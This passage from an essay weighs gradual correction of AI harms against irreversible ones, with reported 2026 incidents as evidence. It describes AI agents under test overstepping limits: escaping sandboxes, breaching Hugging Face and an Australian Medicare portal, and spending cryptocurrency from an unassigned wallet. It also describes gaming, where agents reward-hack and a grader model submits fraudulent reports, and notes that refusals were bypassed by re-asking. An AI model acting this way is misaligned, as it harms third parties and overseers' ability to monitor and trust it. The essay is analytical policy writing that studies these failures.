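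In that July 2026 study, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company.

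The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. V4-Pro was less capable in the simulated attack, but a long attempt cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for one of the closed models.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals take software that security teams designed for testing their own defences and combine it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. A developer can close a resold account if it finds one, but it cannot disable a copy of an open model.

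The same report also gives incrementalists some support. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, because the tools produce so much conspicuous activity on a network. So people can limit the harm even though they can't reverse the release. A company that fixes a flaw in its servers is safer from every copy of the model at once, and a model published in 2026 may be of little use against the defences of 2030.

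That comfort depends on what the model can do. Many organisations are slow to install patches, as NotPetya's victims were, and attackers can retrain an open model or give it better tools. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, defenders could not fix the problem with a patch. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose defences such as screening people who order dangerous materials. Those would work against any model, but countries would need them in place before somebody published the weights.

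### When people have come to rely on AI

Even a hosted model is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. Protests made OpenAI restore GPT-4o, but five months later, in January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Users protested again, and some described the loss as that of a friend or partner, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By its count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

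Incrementalists can take some comfort that OpenAI did retire a product people loved. But many who protested valued GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI had once had to correct the same model for flattery. A fault like this makes people want to keep the product, so user complaints are an unreliable way to detect the fault. No one can take an open model away from people who run it privately, which also means no one can correct it for them.

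Dependence at work is likely to be harder to reverse. A company could stop using AI to write software tomorrow if its programmers still understood the code. But if AI had written nearly all of the code for several years, the company might have to hire and train people before it could safely change anything. Meanwhile, competitors that kept using AI would get ahead. So each company may stay dependent even if all of them would prefer to go back, as students did with TikTok.

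Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a more extreme form of dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's participation. Employers need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI takes over these roles.

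No single step in this process has to look like a mistake. A ministry that hands its paperwork to AI may save money and serve the public better, and a company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers. But the changes can reinforce each other. Companies that employ few people could spend their profits lobbying for favourable laws, while citizens whose work nobody needs could no longer pressure the government by striking. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their institutions in this way, even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes power.

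If this argument is right, slow change does not guarantee that mistakes can be corrected. People might watch every step and still lose the means to go back. But the argument depends on AI replacing people in most economic and political roles, and in spring 2026 AI assisted only about 6 percent of American work hours. Formal rights may also matter more than the argument assumes. Norway's government gets a large share of its revenue from oil, and the country has remained a democracy. However, it had a strong democracy before it found oil, and many other oil-rich countries are autocracies.

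Narayanan and Kapoor also take slowly accumulating harm seriously. They attribute it to people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, and think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. The disagreement is largely about whether people will keep enough control to change course. The precedents can't settle that, because earlier machines always left most work to people.

### Would restricting access make later shocks worse?

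Limiting who can have the most powerful models is the obvious way to avoid an irreversible release, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it would concentrate power and leave society brittle. If only a few companies could hold powerful models, everyone else would have little experience of defending against them and little reason to prepare. If a thief then published the weights, or a hostile country learned to train an equivalent, people would face years of progress all at once. Researchers would also have the access they need to study the models' safety only at those few companies.

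METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, give a rough idea of how large the jump might be. At that rate, the time horizons of models released four to seven months apart differ by a factor of about two to four, and those of models released two years apart differ by a factor of about 100. Danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length, but Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to prefer many small shocks to one large one.

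But a gap also gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers have the same abilities. Whether restriction makes a later shock milder or worse depends on whether defenders use that time. A restricted model also might never leak, whereas publishing it makes it available to everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that, in cybersecurity, automated methods of finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting these abilities would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has since warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting hacking abilities is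 weaker for now.

Their doubts about enforcement are more persuasive. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell models without their safeguards. An article in Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released in late January, performed competitively on structured security tasks with American models only a month or two older. An American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped Kimi's release.

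The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem, since a CFC factory in any country could damage the ozone layer for everyone. Governments used trade limits, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones stop using CFCs. Compliance could also be checked by measuring gases in the air, which is how scientists traced illegal CFC production to eastern China in 2019. Nobody can detect copied model weights that way, so an agreement on AI would have to rely on inspecting the large computing centres where developers train models, and it would do nothing about weights already in circulation.

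History partly supports the fear of concentrated power. CFCs were easier to phase out because few companies made them, but Ethyl's near-monopoly on the lead additive helped it control what people knew about the danger. If governments restrict access to powerful models, they should ensure that researchers not paid by the developers can still examine them.

The incrementalist reply is therefore strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against a delay. A developer can still publish a model's weights after keeping them private for six months, but it can never take them back once they are published. Delay makes outside researchers wait and keeps customers dependent on a company that can change or retire the model. Those drawbacks are probably worth accepting if the model has new and dangerous abilities and defenders use the time to prepare. Waiting would achieve almost nothing for a model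 no more capable than the ones people have already downloaded.

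## Failures by systems that act on their own

A company has to test a model before deciding whether to release it, and in 2026 some of those tests did harm. While OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions on computers to reach a goal, the agents broke into other organisations' systems without any person telling them to. Dynamos, looms and comic books never produced anything comparable to these agentic failures.

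In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to catch an AI system's bad behaviour in minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. They regarded deception by AI as an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score is a poor measure of what the developer wants, the agent learns to score well without doing what the developer wants. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this happens, but predicted that in open-ended real situations such agents would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

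The AI Futures Project objected that people should not give a risk low priority just because they have labelled it speculative. It also doubted that failures make anyone cautious. Its example was Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which posted abuse for hours in 2025 after an untested update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

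### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, is the closest precedent in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to a failure by AI systems that act on their own.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Prices were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more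 than five hours.

The rule made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, its sales target for the next was 4,500, and if they exchanged 100,000, the target was 9,000. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers. Standing offers to buy E-Minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

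At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent or for $100,000 because the only remaining orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

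About five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. They replaced it in 2013 with limits on how far a price could move. On 24 August 2015 the new system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made some funds hard to price, and the exchanges revised the rules again. This is a good example of gradual adaptation, with a prompt first remedy and later corrections.

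A halt worked because every program had to trade through an exchange, which could stop them all at once without knowing which was at fault. The exchange could also trigger the halt automatically because it was already measuring the price that served as the warning sign. Like a faulty circuit, the programs did not resist being stopped. When the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini, the selling program waited five seconds and then continued, without disguising its orders or looking for another way to sell.

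The halt worked without a full diagnosis of the crash. In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-Mini that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

The Flash Crash supports installing an automatic stop in advance, at a point every program must pass through. It is weaker evidence about agentic failure because each program followed a fixed rule that its owner had chosen, and in that respect the crash was more like a cascading blackout.

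### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced an unusually automated attack in which AI agents had taken thousands of actions inside its systems over a weekend. The company went to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Booth recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

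OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software weaknesses. The models got out of OpenAI's isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because it might hold material related to the test. They then used what they found there to improve their scores.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored passwords and keys, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring. Part of this happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

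This breach was serious, but its consequences were limited. It did far less damage than NotPetya, and Hugging Face could change its passwords and keys. However, it could not take back the copied code, whereas the exchanges in 2010 could cancel bad trades.

Perrigo reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days. They had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around late May, one team noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same board, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the board was wiped but came back before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in its technical report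 that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

This is very close to the case that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined in 2025. A system misbehaved in a test, and people noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once, but OpenAI let the test run. The test was also not as harmless as their argument requires. A clumsy robot sent to buy paperclips can do little damage in a shop, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers can do serious damage while people are still testing how good it is.

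OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, since they ran on computers it controlled, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they resisted. The difficulty was noticing the behavior in the first place. An exchange can watch a price, but a developer has no single number to watch that would reveal when an agent has begun to do something forbidden. Neglect was also part of the failure. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents its staff use for their work, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

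### Why the agents cheated

OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe case the company has found and attributes it to models that turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Training may have encouraged this. Sabin describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but found a way to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

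Models are more likely to cheat on hard tasks. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 5 percent of the time and get the right answer by cheating 50 percent of the time, and it scores zero if the scoring program catches it cheating. Cheating then scores better on average unless the program catches more than 90 percent of cheats. If the model can solve the task honestly 40 percent of the time, honesty scores better once the program catches more than 20 percent. Developers give their best models the hardest tasks, where cheating has the largest advantage over honest work.

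This is the boat-racing problem again, so Narayanan and Kapoor identified the right cause in 2025. But they wrongly expected most such agents to be ineffective.

### Breaches that came to light months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and said that, as far as anyone knew at that stage, the agent had not reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

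Hollingworth reports that Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how long the company had taken to disclose it. Officials were also furious about the delay, which is the subject of Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). OpenAI did not cause all of the delay, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays in Canberra.

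The breach also contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that accidents with civilian AI would mostly hurt the careless country. An American company ran a test, but the Australian government had to investigate its own computers.

In September, OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure process, starting with six (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 16 October the list had 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The earliest dated from January and most from May or June, and OpenAI typically found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them.

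On 26 June a model needed to buy something for a test and paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI found out in September. The reasoning the model logged as it worked includes the question of whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". The model that took the hospital data also wrote that its actions might not be ethical before going ahead.

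Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic had already disclosed a case in April involving Mythos, a model it was using internally. According to Booth, the company learned that Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed one of its researchers.

| Incident, 2026 | Harm | Delay | Correction |
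|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents controlled servers and copied private code | Several days, after about six weeks of warning signs | OpenAI paused some work on models and extended its monitoring |
| Medicare portal, June | An agent read non-public files | About three months until Australia knew | OpenAI blocked live internet access in training and evaluation |
| Cryptocurrency payment, June | A model spent someone else's money | More than two months | The same |
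| Hospital bed data, June | A model downloaded 24 years of data without permission | About four months until OpenAI disclosed it | The same |

A few months is quick compared with the decades governments took to act on lead or asbestos, but slow compared with the pace of AI development. At the rate METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that AI could complete grew almost 80 percent longer in the three months before Australia learned of the breach. By the time anyone could learn from the harm in June, developers were working on the generation of models after the one that caused it.

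Cutting models off from the internet is a sensible way to prevent accidents during tests, but it can't be a permanent solution because customers buy agents largely to do things online.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the incidents on 14 September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay of more than 13,000 words. They place themselves between two groups. Many people who work on AI safety saw the incidents as proof that developers can't give capable agents the right goals, and expected worse incidents as agents improve. Many security specialists saw them as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions.

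In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit several mistakes in their original argument. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate a model, rather than once it is widely deployed. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to the unevenness of AI's abilities, which they call jaggedness, and so underestimated how quickly models could improve at particular tasks such as hacking.

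The admission about development matters most, because their forecast of gradual change relied on a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effects. In the Hugging Face case, that chain was very short. A company tested a model, and the model attacked Hugging Face, which had never decided to use it. Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that arrive through diffusion, so the caution of hospitals and the limited use of AI in most firms do not prevent failures inside AI companies.

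The uneven abilities of AI systems weaken the argument about earlier tests. In practice, an agent can be excellent at breaking into a well-run company but unreliable at following instructions. If abilities improved together, an agent that was bad at following instructions would be too clumsy to break in.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents are primarily a security problem, and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They do not think an agent out of its developer's control is catastrophic in itself. They want people to identify specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and prepare for each. They also want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

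There is good evidence that neglect played a large part. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service outside it. She had previously audited systems for nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. If neglect is the main cause, agents are comparable to the steamboats and meatpacking plants that regulation made safer.

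Neglect does not fully explain these failures, because an AI system can search for weaknesses in its surroundings, which a steamboat with a weak boiler cannot do. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that the company always tries to close the gaps its models find, but that nobody can close every gap "a creative AI" might use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point, writing that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need continued investment as agents improve. This is a change from 2025, when they thought that keeping control of AI required no technical breakthroughs, but they remain cautiously optimistic that the right investment can keep pace.

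### The continuity hypothesis

Of their claims, Kapoor and Narayanan think the continuity hypothesis has held up best. For rogue agents, they take it to mean that bad behaviour becomes obvious, and the public hears about it, while the agents are still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks. People then have time to respond before the failures become dangerous.

So far the facts fit the argument for gradual adaptation. No one reported an injury in any of these cases, and the agents left plenty of evidence, writing down their doubts about what they were doing in logs that people could read. The public reacted strongly, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit safety campaigners for keeping up the pressure.

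Critics answer that small early failures are reassuring only if later systems do not get better at hiding them. Many people who work on AI safety expect agents to learn to reason covertly, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and expect failures to become more common and more damaging as a result. If the model that spent the cryptocurrency had written nothing down, investigators would have known about the payment but had no record of why it happened.

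A list of known incidents can also mislead. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in one year and developers detect 80. The next year agents cause 300, but they have become harder to monitor and developers detect only 60. The published number would fall by a quarter while the true number tripled. Known cases may already be a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a late-September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may prove trivial, but nobody can infer a trend from 19 cases out of so many.

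Incrementalists can fairly reply that the delays reflect poor monitoring in the past. OpenAI discovered many of the June cases in August and September because it had started to look for them after the Hugging Face breach. It now monitors all its training and evaluation, so delays should shrink. The newest case on its list happened on 6 October and was public by 16 October. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a list published in mid-October can include only the October cases that OpenAI found quickly. October cases that take three months to find would not appear until January.

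The October case is also troubling because the model involved, which OpenAI uses to grade other models, tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings, according to Forlini. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would help people detect deception by AI. It probably does, but somebody needs to check a detector that can itself deceive.

Even if every failure were visible, the argument would have a gap, because the worst failure in a series can be much worse than the one before it. Computer worms had been a publicly known threat for almost thirty years before NotPetya, which still caught large companies unprepared. The severity of an agent's failure depends on what the agent happens to reach. An agent that breaks into a website with hospital statistics may behave exactly like one that breaks into a hospital's working systems.

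The continuity hypothesis is therefore plausible for the agents of 2026 but unproven for their successors. It would be more convincing if developers found new incidents within days, outside investigators could confirm the counts, and developers were finding a growing share of incidents themselves, before a victim complained. Hugging Face discovered its own breach before OpenAI told it anything.

### How companies and governments responded

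Early warnings help only if people act on them. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the Hugging Face breach and published a technical report in August alongside an outside review by METR. By late September, it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. But the industry as a whole did not slow down. Hof notes in *More agents go rogue* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September, the day before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach.

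According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published guidance in October on handling incidents with rogue agents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance appeared three months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas American insurers and engineers needed fifteen years to agree on a single electrical code.

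This is the kind of adaptation that incrementalists predict, and it happened quickly. But the practices are voluntary, as the American electricity industry's reliability standards were for almost four decades after the 1965 blackout. The electrical code worked partly because insurers, who paid for fires, had a reason to enforce it. AI companies will have a similar reason if courts or legislatures make them pay for what their agents do, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. Some of that pressure may come from existing law. In August, Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its records.

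Compulsory reporting is further behind. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the legislature's version would have required disclosure and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

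This threshold is badly suited to the continuity hypothesis. If small failures are supposed to warn society, regulators most need to hear about them, but these laws let companies decide whether to report them. OpenAI chose to, and much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from its disclosures. A company with less to gain from openness might have kept quiet, and Australia might never have learned about the incident involving its portal.

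European law may also have a gap. The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk AI, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear how the Act treats a test that was meant to stay isolated but did not. If the exemption covers such tests, European legislators made the same assumption as Narayanan and Kapoor, that the danger begins when a product reaches its users.
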